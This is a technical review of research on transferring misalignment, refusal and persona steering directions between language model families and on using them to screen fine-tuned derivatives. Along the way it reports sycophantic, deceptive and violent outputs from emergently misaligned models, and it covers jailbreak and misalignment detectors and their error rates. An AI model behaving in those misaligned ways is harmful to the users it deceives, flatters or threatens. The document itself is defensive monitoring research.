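Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred the directions closest to misalignment. They used the shared features of their crosscoder to move "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" persona vectors from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B. Their main evidence is a set of sample replies. When steered with the transferred sycophantic vector, Qwen flattered the user much as Llama did with the original.

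The paper reports, alongside this result, low cosines between the persona vectors and the crosscoder's features, but these do not measure the transfer. The main text does not report what share of Qwen's answers became sycophantic, or compare the transferred vector with a random vector or Qwen's own persona vector. It would also help to know whether the transferred "evil" vector makes Qwen more sycophantic, since all three vectors might encode a general tendency to play a role.

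Kim and Han report refusal rates for their refusal direction in Mistral, counting an answer to a harmful request as a refusal if a safety classifier judged it safe. Their largest figure, an increase of 0.46, is the difference between subtracting the direction and adding it, both at full strength. Adding it to an unsteered model has a smaller effect.

| Requests | No steering | Transferred direction added | Mistral's own direction added | Random vector added |
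|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 81 | 86 | 89 | 82 |
| JailbreakBench | 33 | 65 | 54 | 47 |
| XSTest | 86 | 100 | 94 | 88 |

The 0.46 comes from XSTest, where adding the direction raised the rate of safe answers by only 14 points because Mistral already answered 86% of the requests safely. On JailbreakBench, adding the direction raised the rate by 32 points, but adding a random vector raised it by 14. Subtracting the random vector also raised the rate, from 33% to 40%. Kim and Han report the 7-point difference between adding and subtracting the random vector, which obscures most of its effect because both raised the rate. Almost any disturbance to the model may make some harmful answers vaguer or less coherent, and the classifier would then judge them safe.

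The transferred directions for sentiment and emotion had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own. For both, the random vector had a much smaller effect or the opposite effect. Neither the transferred directions nor Mistral's own consistently affected social bias.

Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) covers all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Pinto (2026) summarises its main results in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*. With the best strength chosen for each pair, transferred directions had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the target's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. Their advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). At a fixed strength, transferred directions barely changed the outcome (−0.004 on average).

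Choosing the best strength for each pair makes any method look better than it is. If the measured win rate at each strength has a random error of 5 points, the best of four will be about 5 points too high on average, which is as large as the gap between the transferred directions and the baseline. Pinto notes that the number of usable strengths ranged from one to four depending on the model and method, so the comparison between methods may also be biased.

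According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal found that transfer worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and worsened in smaller ones. Armstrong and colleagues did not see this limit in their own results, where the two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect when the map was fitted on suitable requests.

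### How well do the controls rule out a generic effect?

A transferred direction can appear to work for reasons largely unrelated to the behaviour. In steering, adding any vector of the same size might change the answers. In detection, the positive and negative examples might differ in some obvious way that every model represents. The table compares the main ways to check for these problems.

| Test | Check | Result | Explanation still open |
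|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal steering, Armstrong and colleagues | Random donor directions sent through the map | At most 1% of the effect of the target's own direction | Other meaningful directions might also cause refusals |
| Harm detection, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | Classifier using surface features only | AUROC 0.54, against 1.00 for the transferred probe | The map may have learned the contrast from its training texts |
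| Lie detection, Nyoma | Honest prompts padded to equal length | AUROC 0.87 to 0.90 for Qwen and SmolLM2, near 0 from Qwen to Phi-3 | The detector may respond to the instruction to lie |
| Refusal steering, Kim and Han | One random vector | 14 points on JailbreakBench, against 32 | Part of the effect is generic |
| Concept steering, Agarwal | Baseline method | Win rate of 65.7%, against 71.0% | Most of the win rate may be generic |
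| Persona steering, Jiralerspong and Bricken | None in the main text | Sample replies only | Any vector of similar size might have some effect |

As a control, Armstrong and colleagues passed a random donor direction through the map. The mapped direction lies mainly in dimensions that vary on real text, which makes it a stronger control than an ordinary random vector, which mostly points along dimensions that the model hardly uses. It still caused almost no refusals.

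The test by Armstrong and colleagues could still be stricter. They did not include a direction computed from shuffled labels, a control that Bonás and colleagues' transferred direction failed in Llama. They could also have added the transferred sentiment direction and counted refusals, to see whether a meaningful but unrelated direction has the same effect.

Such controls matter even more for misalignment than for refusal, because many kinds of disturbance to a model's activations could make its answers look either more or less misaligned. Disturbance alone rarely makes a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals are fairly specific evidence of a direction's effect. When Syed transferred a misalignment direction between families, random directions changed the models' behaviour about as much as the transferred one did.

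## Has a misalignment direction itself been transferred between families?

In the only study to have tried this, published in June 2026, Syed transferred emergent-misalignment directions between small models from four families. Syed concluded that a direction from one family can be used to screen derivatives of another but not to correct them. The transferred directions usually distinguished a fine-tuned model from its base model, but it is much less certain that they detected misalignment. Correction may have failed only because the vectors were too long.

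### Twelve transfers between four small models

Syed fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B on the same set of about 6,000 insecure-code examples. He used the same settings for all four, except that Gemma's training texts had a shorter maximum length because of limited memory.

Nearly everything else relied on one set of 115 prompts, about power-seeking, deception, manipulation, sycophancy, harmless facts, neutral reasoning and coding. A pattern-matching program flagged an answer if it contained code or referred to insecure code. Each base model had 4 flagged answers. After fine-tuning, Qwen had 76, Llama 72, Ministral 50 and Gemma 43.

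Each direction is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's, taken at the final layer and the last prompt token. For each of the twelve ordered pairs of models, Syed fitted a ridge map from the donor's activations to the target's and applied it to the donor's direction. In the first test, Syed scored the target's activations along the transferred direction and counted how often the score correctly distinguished the fine-tuned target from its base. In the second, Syed subtracted a quarter, a half or all of the transferred vector from the fine-tuned target's activation and recounted the flagged answers, keeping the strength that worked best.

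| Donor and target | Separation accuracy | 95% interval | Flagged, no steering | Flagged, best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 77% | 64–85% | 70 | 27 |
| Llama to Qwen | 75% | 68–81% | 70 | 70 |
| Ministral to Qwen | 85% | 67–87% | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen to Llama | 77% | 67–83% | 79 | 33 |
| Gemma to Llama | 87% | 75–93% | 79 | 56 |
| Ministral to Llama | 92% | 74–93% | 82 | 69 |
| Qwen to Ministral | 72% | 65–80% | 55 | 30 |
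| Gemma to Ministral | 90% | 84–93% | 55 | 35 |
| Llama to Ministral | 80% | 69–84% | 55 | 55 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 23% | 4–97% | 49 | 49 |
| Llama to Gemma | 93% | 8–97% | 49 | 49 |
| Ministral to Gemma | 90% | 20–97% | 50 | 50 |

In the nine pairs where Gemma is not the target, accuracy averages 82% and every interval stays above 50%. We can learn almost nothing from the three pairs where Gemma is the target, because their intervals are too wide. Counting error alone would give at most about 8 points either way, so resampling the prompts must have changed the direction or the threshold, sometimes enough to reverse the classification. Accuracy from Qwen to Gemma is 23%, well below chance, although Syed writes that all twelve pairs beat chance.

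Steering reduced the number of flagged answers in six of the twelve pairs, by between 13 and 46. Across all twelve, the reduction was almost uncorrelated with separation accuracy (about 0.09), and the pair with the highest accuracy had no reduction. The smallest reduction, 13 answers, is close to the noise, since the number of flagged answers from the unsteered Llama derivative rose from 72 to 83 when Syed generated its answers a second time.

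### Why did random vectors work as well?

To check that an effect was specific, Syed repeated each successful steering run with three control vectors of the same length. One was random, one was at right angles to the real direction, and one came from the wrong layer or the wrong donor. A direction passed if every control produced less than half the reduction that the direction did.

Subtracting a model's own direction removed 38 flagged answers in Qwen, 51 in Llama, 38 in Ministral and 21 in Gemma. In the first three models, random vectors and vectors at right angles to the direction changed the count by at most 2. Gemma's direction failed the comparison with one random vector and passed it with three others. Six transferred directions had an effect, but all six failed the comparison with a random vector, and four of them failed all three controls. Syed concludes that the transferred directions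 disrupt the target model generally instead of acting on misalignment.

Random vectors did almost nothing to the Qwen derivative in the first experiment, but a random vector removed at least 22 of its flagged answers in the second. The derivative, layer and range of strengths were apparently the same in both. The random vectors differed in length, because each was matched in length to the direction it was compared with. The simplest explanation for the different results is that the transferred vectors were much longer than the target's own, long enough for any vector of that length to disturb the answer.

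The reported effect sizes point the same way. Syed describes them as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and gives 222.9 for Gemma to Llama with an accuracy of 87%. These can't both be right. An accuracy of 87% corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.3, and with a $d$ of 222.9 there would be no errors. The figures are probably raw gaps, that is, dot products with the unscaled vectors. Llama's own direction $v$ then gives a gap of $v\cdot v = \lVert v\rVert^2 = 18.6$, and a transferred vector $w$ gives at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$. So

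$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{222.9}{18.6} \approx 12,$$

and the vector from Gemma was at least twelve times as long as Llama's own.

A map fitted on few prompts can easily produce such a vector. Suppose a donor coordinate varies by only 0.1 across the prompts, and the map multiplies it by 10 to match a coordinate in the target. If fine-tuning moves the donor coordinate by 5, the transferred vector moves by 50. The ridge penalty is supposed to keep such multipliers small, but Syed set it to 1 for every pair, and its effect depends on the scale of the donor's activations. Along one dimension, the penalty multiplies the coefficient by $s/(s+1)$, where $s$ is the sum of the donor's squared activations over the prompts. This factor is 0.5 when $s$ is 1 and 0.9999 when $s$ is 10,000.

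This could also explain what Syed calls the donor–receiver topology, in which Gemma and Qwen are good donors and Llama is a poor one. Gemma's direction steered three other models, Qwen's two, Ministral's one and Llama's none. The models' own gaps follow the same order, at 614.4 for Gemma, 95.5 for Qwen, 24.0 for Ministral and 18.6 for Llama. The apparent difference in how the families represent misalignment may instead be a difference in the size of their activations. If so, there would be no basis for the advice to take reference directions from Gemma or Qwen.

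Syed changed one activation, at the last prompt token after the final layer. Only the output layer uses that activation, to choose the first token of the answer. All of these steering effects, within and between models, therefore come from changing how the answer begins. A derivative that would have started with a line of code starts with an ordinary word instead and continues in prose. A long random vector can cause this change as well as any other vector can.

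The experiment would be easy to fix by scaling each transferred vector to the length of the target's own direction and comparing it with about twenty random vectors instead of one. A single random vector is an unreliable control. In 1,536 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction, so the random and right-angled controls should give similar results, but the vector from Gemma to Qwen failed one control and passed the other. If the shortened transferred vectors still reduced flagged answers and the random ones did not, the main negative finding would be reversed. If neither had an effect, the transferred vectors would contain little that is usable in the target.

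The map's linearity is probably not the main problem, although Syed suggests that nonlinear maps might give more specific control. Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal between families with the same kind of linear map, fitted on thousands of texts, and random directions sent through their maps had almost no effect.

### Misalignment or code?

Syed's claim that screening works is based on the separation test. These problems with length do not affect that test, because making a vector longer multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The main question about the test is what the direction separates.

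Syed flagged any answer that contained code, whatever the code was for. After fine-tuning, Llama's answers were flagged on 12 of 15 neutral reasoning prompts, and Qwen's on 7 of 15 harmless questions. A model that replies to a factual question with a Python function is faulty but not obviously malicious. The count would also miss malicious answers that contain no code. Schreiber and Goldstein asked two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about being betrayed by someone they trusted. Neither completion contained code, but the version trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and making them beg for their life at gunpoint.

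Models this small may not have been broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code consistently caused misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions an average of 0% of the time. Some other behaviour did get worse, with discrimination rising by 18% of the maximum possible amount, but counting code would not detect that either.

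The direction may mostly represent code. Every answer in the training data is code, and the activation at the end of the prompt determines the answer's first token, so fine-tuning should push that activation towards tokens that open a program. Murphy and Brostow found that directions for single words carry over between families with one rotation. A direction that meant "begin with code" would probably transfer too, and would separate the fine-tuned models from their bases, as Syed reports. One could check this by multiplying each direction by the model's output vectors and listing the tokens it makes most likely. If these were mostly "import" and "def", the separation results would reflect a formatting habit rather than misalignment.

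In a larger model, the same contrast may capture more than this. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations of Qwen3.5-27B from those of a version fine-tuned on insecure code, averaging over all tokens of 6,000 prompts. They scored harmfulness and unrequested code separately. When they added the resulting vectors to the base model, harmful answers became common in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, and those answers contained less unrequested code than the fine-tuned model's. However, both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they measure whether a model complies and not the unrequested harm that emergent misalignment also includes.

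### What the separation test leaves out

Syed's test between families compared one insecure-code derivative with its own base in each target. It included no harmless derivative, so a direction that responded to any fine-tuning could have scored just as well. This matters because an auditor who has the base model can already see that a derivative differs from it, and needs to know whether the difference is harmful.

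In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report that this danger is real. From each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they took seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, then tracked how far fine-tuning moved the model along each direction. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the model in nearly the same direction within this seven-dimensional space, but by different distances. In Mistral and Qwen, the direction differed as well.

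The distance a model had moved along the main axis of change also did not reliably indicate how often it gave misaligned answers. Two Llama derivatives had moved equally far, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. A detector using only that axis would have treated them alike, but the full set of seven numbers distinguished them. This result supports screening by activations in general, but not with a single direction.

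Syed tries to rule out an effect of fine-tuning itself only once, with the secure-code control in Qwen, which showed an effect of exactly zero. That result is odd because training on secure code should teach the model to begin its answers with code, and this should be visible at the point where the activations were recorded.

Other controls had at least a slight effect. Haseeb and Tahir took a Qwen derivative trained on good medical advice and replaced five of its attention heads with those of the base model. Its preference for misaligned answers went from −0.151 to −0.147, a small change of the kind expected from a working control. Training on secure code, also used as a control, can have a large effect. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four large models on the two code datasets and had a judge score their answers for alignment out of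 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code lowered Qwen3-235B's alignment score about a third as much as training on insecure code did. It also made the GPT models' answers to repeated questions less consistent, even though their alignment scores did not fall.

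The most likely explanation is still that Syed compared the base model with itself. Even if the adapter loaded, it may not have trained. Adapters of this type normally start with one of their two matrices at zero, so an untrained one leaves every activation unchanged. Checking whether the secure derivative's answers differ from the base model's would take minutes.

If the control did fail, the study cannot separate the effect of insecure code from the effect of training on code in general, even within a single model. A better version would train a secure-code derivative in all four families and score each one along the insecure-code directions, both the one from its own family and those transferred from the others. Low scores for all of them would make the case for screening much stronger. If they scored as high as the insecure derivatives, the direction would be detecting training on code,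 and most of the models it flagged in practice would be ordinary programming models.

### What can a map learn from 115 prompts?

The map is the other weak point. If it was fitted on 115 activations, it has rank at most 115, so every transferred direction lies in a subspace of at most 115 dimensions, while Gemma's activations have 2,304.

The shift caused by fine-tuning may be especially hard to transfer between models, because a map fitted on the base model can't capture anything new that fine-tuning adds.

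The paper doesn't quite make clear which activations Syed used to fit the maps. It calls them "aligned activations", which could mean that they are paired by prompt or that they come from the aligned base models. If the fine-tuned models had been included, there could have been up to 230 examples, and the map would have been fitted on the same contrast it was meant to transfer. It would then have reproduced the target's own direction almost exactly, and accuracy would have been close to 99.6%. Accuracy was mostly far lower, so the maps were presumably fitted on base models only. That would make the nine consistent results more interesting, since the maps were fitted without any examples from fine-tuned models.

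However, the direction, the map and the test all used the same 115 prompts. Qwen is 1,536 dimensions wide, so a map from Qwen has far more coefficients than there are prompts and can fit them almost perfectly without working on others. Fitting the map on several thousand unrelated texts and testing it on new prompts would remove both this problem and the limit on rank. Accuracy might then fall because the test would no longer reuse the fitting prompts, or rise because the map would be better.

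Syed also used the steering rule instead of the probe rule for the separation test. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, that choice worsened results most when Gemma was the target, as it is in all three of Syed's unstable results. The probe rule might make those results stable. However, *Social-JEPA* (2026), which shares probes between separately trained models of other kinds, warns that such transfer is reliable only when the map can be inverted without magnifying errors and works on new data. The choice of rule would matter less for the other nine pairs.

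### Do families go wrong in the same way?

Even a perfect map would be of little use if the same harmful data changed each family differently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) provides the broadest evidence on this. The table shows six of its eight models and four of its eight behaviours. Each figure is the average worsening as a percentage of the maximum possible worsening.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
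|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 73.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.6 | 44.6 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6 | 40.8 | 17.2 | 32.0 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.0 | 58.7 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.9 | 42.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The amount of misalignment varies widely between models, and family doesn't predict it well. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B are at opposite ends of the range that most models fall in, as are two generations of Gemma. An auditor can't assume that a threshold set on one model's derivatives will work for another's.

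The mix of behaviours varies less. After removing each dataset's average effect, a single component that raises all eight behaviours together explains 77.5% of the variation. This suggests that fine-tunes differ mainly in their overall level of misalignment, which is encouraging for transfer. The second component (9.8%) is mostly deception, and the third (4.1%) is mostly help with weapons of mass destruction.

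Some pairs of models still changed in quite different ways. The correlation between their average changes in the eight behaviours is 0.80 for Ministral and Llama and 0.74 for Gemma-3-12B and Llama, but only 0.41 for Ministral and Gemma-3-12B. Ministral got worse on nearly all the behaviours, while Gemma mostly became more deceptive. A direction made from Gemma's misaligned answers might therefore mostly capture deception and miss a Ministral derivative that gives dangerous instructions honestly.

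Gemma-4-31B's large figure for deception represents a raw increase of 12 points, as the model already deceived in 70% of the test cases before fine-tuning. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of general ability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. It was the only model that became much worse after training on secure code, by 27.5% of the maximum, which makes it a good model for running the control missing from Syed's work. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the differences are partly due to chance.

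The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be near zero because the model didn't learn what the datasets taught, rather than because it resists misalignment. Two of the datasets train sycophancy and hallucination directly, yet the model showed neither on the few questions suitable for checking this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* gives a plausible reason. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers have ordinary attention, and in the other 48 the adapter could not modify the part that passes information between tokens. Such a model would have no misalignment for a transferred direction to detect, so a screen tested on it would look perfect or useless depending on how the results were counted.

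Published fine-tunes also show both similarities and differences between families. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 derivatives of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma-3-12B with their base models. The derivatives were worse on average in many risk categories, but the size and sometimes the sign of the shift differed between the two families. Respect for copyright improved in both families.

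The way misalignment spreads is more similar across families. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmful answers from one combination of topic and task at a time, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. The misbehaviour carried over more strongly to other topics with the same task than to other tasks on the same topic. Results for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B support this pattern. Costa and Vicente also found that, after training on insecure code, all four of their models gave more extreme ratings on a moral questionnaire while playing various characters. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Secure code raised it to 48%, so here too part of the change comes from fine-tuning on code.

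As with models of different sizes, these similarities in behaviour make a shared direction plausible but don't establish one. Even within a single family, training data can matter more than these similarities. Li and colleagues found that an insecure-code direction made a medical-advice derivative of the same Olmo model worse.

### Has anyone repeated it on larger models?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Syed's transfers or a version with larger models. Later studies of what misaligned models have in common mostly compare models derived from the same base model (Haseeb and Tahir) or compute the direction separately for each model (Cao and colleagues).

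Nghiem and colleagues come closest. Their seven trait directions come from prompts alone, so a new base model needs no misaligned derivative, and the resulting seven numbers mean the same thing whatever the model's width. After division by the length of each model's typical activation, which varied about 80-fold between models, the main axis of change was similar in all four families. Its cosine with an axis computed from all of them together was 0.96 for Gemma, 0.91 for Llama, 0.86 for Mistral and 0.81 for Qwen. (Each family contributes to the joint axis, which raises these figures somewhat.)

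They then trained a separate detector for each model, using known derivatives of that model. On three new datasets, the detectors reached an AUROC of 0.989. They also tested two 14-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen2.5 and Phi families, and found that the signal can persist but a change of architecture may require recalibration. The obvious next step is to train one detector on three families and apply it to the fourth. This test would need no activation map, and the data already exist, including derivatives trained on harmless mathematics.

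## How many errors would a screen with a transferred direction make?

Screening only requires reading a model's activations, so Sadeghi and Becker's results for transferred probes are a starting point for estimating how many errors a screen would make. Those results concern truthfulness and sentiment, not misalignment.

### How much a probe loses in transfer

In each of their three models (a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma), Sadeghi and Becker started from the difference in means $v$ and adjusted it for the variation within each class:

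$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}v.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much activations vary among texts of the same class. A very large $\lambda$ leaves $v$ almost unchanged, while a smaller one gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. With the best $\lambda$, each model's own probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new texts.

They then used the probe rule to transfer the adjusted probes between models, and the steering rule to transfer the plain differences in means. To compare the steering vectors fairly, they set their strengths so that all changed next-word predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They measured how far each vector shifted the model's preference for true answers or positive words.

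| Share of the target's own result that the transferred vector kept | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (AUROC above 0.5) | 81–91% | 86–91% |
| Steering (shift in preference) | 44–69% | 65–93% |

Reading kept a larger share than steering in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept. However, nine of the twelve are inconclusive under the rule Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, which counts a share of at least 80% as strong and one below 50% as weak. Most of the steering results fell in between. The inconclusive results matter little for screening, because all twelve probes passed the 80% threshold.

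A bigger caveat is that AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe with an AUROC near 1 can lose much of its separation while its AUROC hardly changes. The transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the separation, measured as the gap between the classes in standard deviations. The twelve results also come from just three models, so they are not independent.

A third test is closer to screening, because its labels depend on what the model does. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model trivia questions, sampled six answers to each, and trained a probe to detect questions with no correct answer among the six. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC. But for most of the questions with no correct answer, the model had replied that it didn't know, so the probe may mainly predict that reply.

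The adjustment for variation was essential in Gemma, whose own difference in means is a poor probe. Even for sentiment, Gemma's difference in means had an AUROC of only 0.63 in Gemma itself, and 0.52 to 0.58 when moved into Llama or Qwen with the probe rule. The differences in means from Llama and Qwen worked better for sentiment in Gemma than Gemma's own did.

For example, suppose the two classes differ by (3, 3), and activations within each class have a standard deviation of 30 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. A probe along (3, 3) mostly picks up irrelevant variation in the first coordinate, and its AUROC is 0.56. Dividing each coordinate of the probe by the within-class variance gives (0.003, 3), which has an AUROC of 0.98. The usual methods for finding misalignment directions all produce plain differences in means, so an auditor should make this adjustment in the donor before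 transferring the direction, especially if the donor is a Gemma model.

The results also depend on which tokens the auditor scores. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions at the last token. When they applied the same directions to every token and kept the highest score, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and concept.

### From AUROC to false alarms

Nobody has measured these error rates for a transferred misalignment direction, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose a target's own probe detects misaligned derivatives with an AUROC of 0.97, which is 0.47 above chance. A transferred probe that keeps 81% to 91% of that 0.47 would have an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93.

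Suppose also that the scores of harmless and misaligned derivatives are normally distributed with the same spread. The gap between their averages, in standard deviations, is then

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its average. To catch 90% of misaligned derivatives, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations below their average, so the false-alarm rate is $1-\Phi(d-1.28)$. For an AUROC of 0.88, the gap is 1.66. The threshold is then only 0.38 standard deviations above the harmless average, and 35% of harmless derivatives exceed it.

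The last column of the table assumes that 1 derivative in 100 is misaligned.

| AUROC | Gap | False alarms when the screen catches 90% | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (target's own probe) | 2.66 | 8% | 9.8% |
| 0.93 | 2.09 | 21% | 4.1% |
| 0.88 | 1.66 | 35% | 2.5% |

Among 10,000 derivatives, 100 would be misaligned, and each screen would catch 90 of them. The target's own probe would also flag about 830 harmless derivatives. The weakest transferred probe, whose AUROC is 0.09 lower, would flag about 3,480, roughly four times as many.

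Even the weakest screen could be useful as a first step before more expensive tests, because it would clear about 6,430 of the 10,000 derivatives and only 10 of those would be misaligned. It would be a poor basis for removing models from a website, since 39 of every 40 flags would be wrong. With a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of harmless derivatives, one flag in five would be right, but the screen would catch only 25 of the 100 misaligned derivatives. The target's own probe would catch 63 at the same false-alarm rate.

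Real scores may not be normally distributed, and a screen can then perform much worse than the normal model predicts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal state to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In Llama-2-7B, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for one type of attack. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 11.4% of these attacks, whereas the normal model predicts 73%. The other attacks scored just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would have caught them all while flagging 7.6% of harmless prompts. With a target of flagging 1% of harmless prompts, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across attack types.

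Nghiem and colleagues tested something close to a single-direction screen for emergent misalignment, without transferring the direction between models. In each of four models, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations along the model's own "evil" persona vector, and used this to predict the rate of misaligned answers. They applied the method to 468 checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The AUROC was 0.939. The screen missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 25.5% of the safe ones, somewhat fewer than the 34% that the normal model predicts. So a single direction can produce many false alarms even in the model it comes from.

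### Why averaging over prompts helps only up to a point

An auditor can score a derivative on many prompts and average the results. Nghiem and colleagues use 115 neutral prompts and subtract the base model's average on the same prompts, leaving only the change due to fine-tuning. If the errors on different prompts are independent, averaging quickly removes them.

But some errors are the same on every prompt. Fine-tuning on legal documents, for example, might shift the activations in much the same way whatever the user asks. If the transferred direction happens to point partly along that shift, every prompt gives too high a score. Let $\rho$ be the share of the error variance that all prompts for one derivative have in common, and $d_1$ the gap with a single prompt. With $m$ prompts, the gap becomes

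$$d_m = \frac{d_1}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}}.$$

The weakest probe in the table has an AUROC of 0.88, which we assume applies to a single prompt. If errors were fully independent across prompts, using ten prompts would reduce the false-alarm rate from 35% to practically zero. If half of the error variance were shared, ten prompts would reduce it to 17% and 115 prompts to 14.5%, and no number of prompts would get it below 14%.

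An error that affects all derivatives of a base model equally is harmless, because the auditor can move the threshold to compensate. Errors are harmful when they differ between derivatives but stay the same across prompts. A second donor direction may reduce these errors if it doesn't produce the same ones.

Sadeghi and Becker compared texts within one model rather than derivatives with one another, so their results can't be used to estimate $\rho$. To estimate it, an auditor would need to score many harmless derivatives of the same base model on the same prompts and measure how much their average scores differ.

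### Why each base model needs its own threshold

An auditor can partly correct for differences in activation scale by dividing activations by their typical length, which is about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma at the layers Sadeghi and Becker used. This makes the units comparable, but the average and spread of harmless derivatives' scores can still differ between base models.

The probe rule can have the same problem, even though it estimates the donor's score in the donor's own units, because a regression's predictions vary less than the quantity they predict. Suppose harmless cases average 0 in the donor and misaligned ones average 4, with the threshold at 2. If the estimated scores correlate at 0.7 with the donor's, the gap can shrink to 0.7² = 0.49 of its original size. The misaligned average in the target is then 1.96, so the old threshold misses about half of the misaligned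 cases.

Nghiem and colleagues found that a detector's threshold can fail even when it ranks checkpoints perfectly. They fitted a ridge regression for each model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from seven trait scores, then tested it on a new dataset. In Mistral, the AUROC was 1.000, but the detector flagged all 45 safe checkpoints. In Qwen, the AUROC was 0.993, but the detector missed all 8 dangerous ones. Each detector was tested on the same model it was fitted to, so only the training data had changed.

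They also ran a version of the test suggested in the previous section. They fitted one detector to derivatives of their four smaller models and used it on the two models with 14 billion parameters. The trait directions came from each model's own activations, so this tests whether the detector and its threshold transfer, but not whether a direction does. The table compares ridge regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

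| Target | Detector | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ridge regression | 0.989 | 0% | 14.7% |
| Phi-4 | Random forest | 0.992 | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ridge regression | 0.936 | 34.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Random forest | 0.832 | 100% | 0% |

The Phi-4 result is the most encouraging evidence so far that a detector of emergent misalignment can work in a new family, since none of the four smaller models was a Phi. But the same detectors did badly in the larger Qwen, even though the four included a smaller Qwen2.5. The threshold was only part of the problem, because even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, ridge regression would have missed 18.2% of the dangerous Qwen checkpoints and the random forest 38.2%.

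To set a threshold for a new base model, the auditor needs scores from harmless derivatives of that model. If the auditor sets the threshold at the highest of $n$ harmless scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above $q$ is $(1-q)^n$. With 150 derivatives and $q$ = 1%, this chance is 22%, and reducing it to 5% takes 299 derivatives.

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), a study of factory inspection, reaches the same conclusion about 150 images of normal products and adds that related cases should count as one. An auditor would therefore count 115 prompts or a dozen checkpoints from one fine-tune as a single case.

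Collecting hundreds of harmless derivatives is feasible for small models. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), a paper on finding hidden triggers in an adapter's weights, used 400 harmless adapters for each of three base models (a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma).

The harmless cases used to set the threshold also have to resemble those the screen will be used on. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts removed most of the excess false alarms, but in Llama-2 it lowered the average share of attacks caught from 96.5% to 57.0%.

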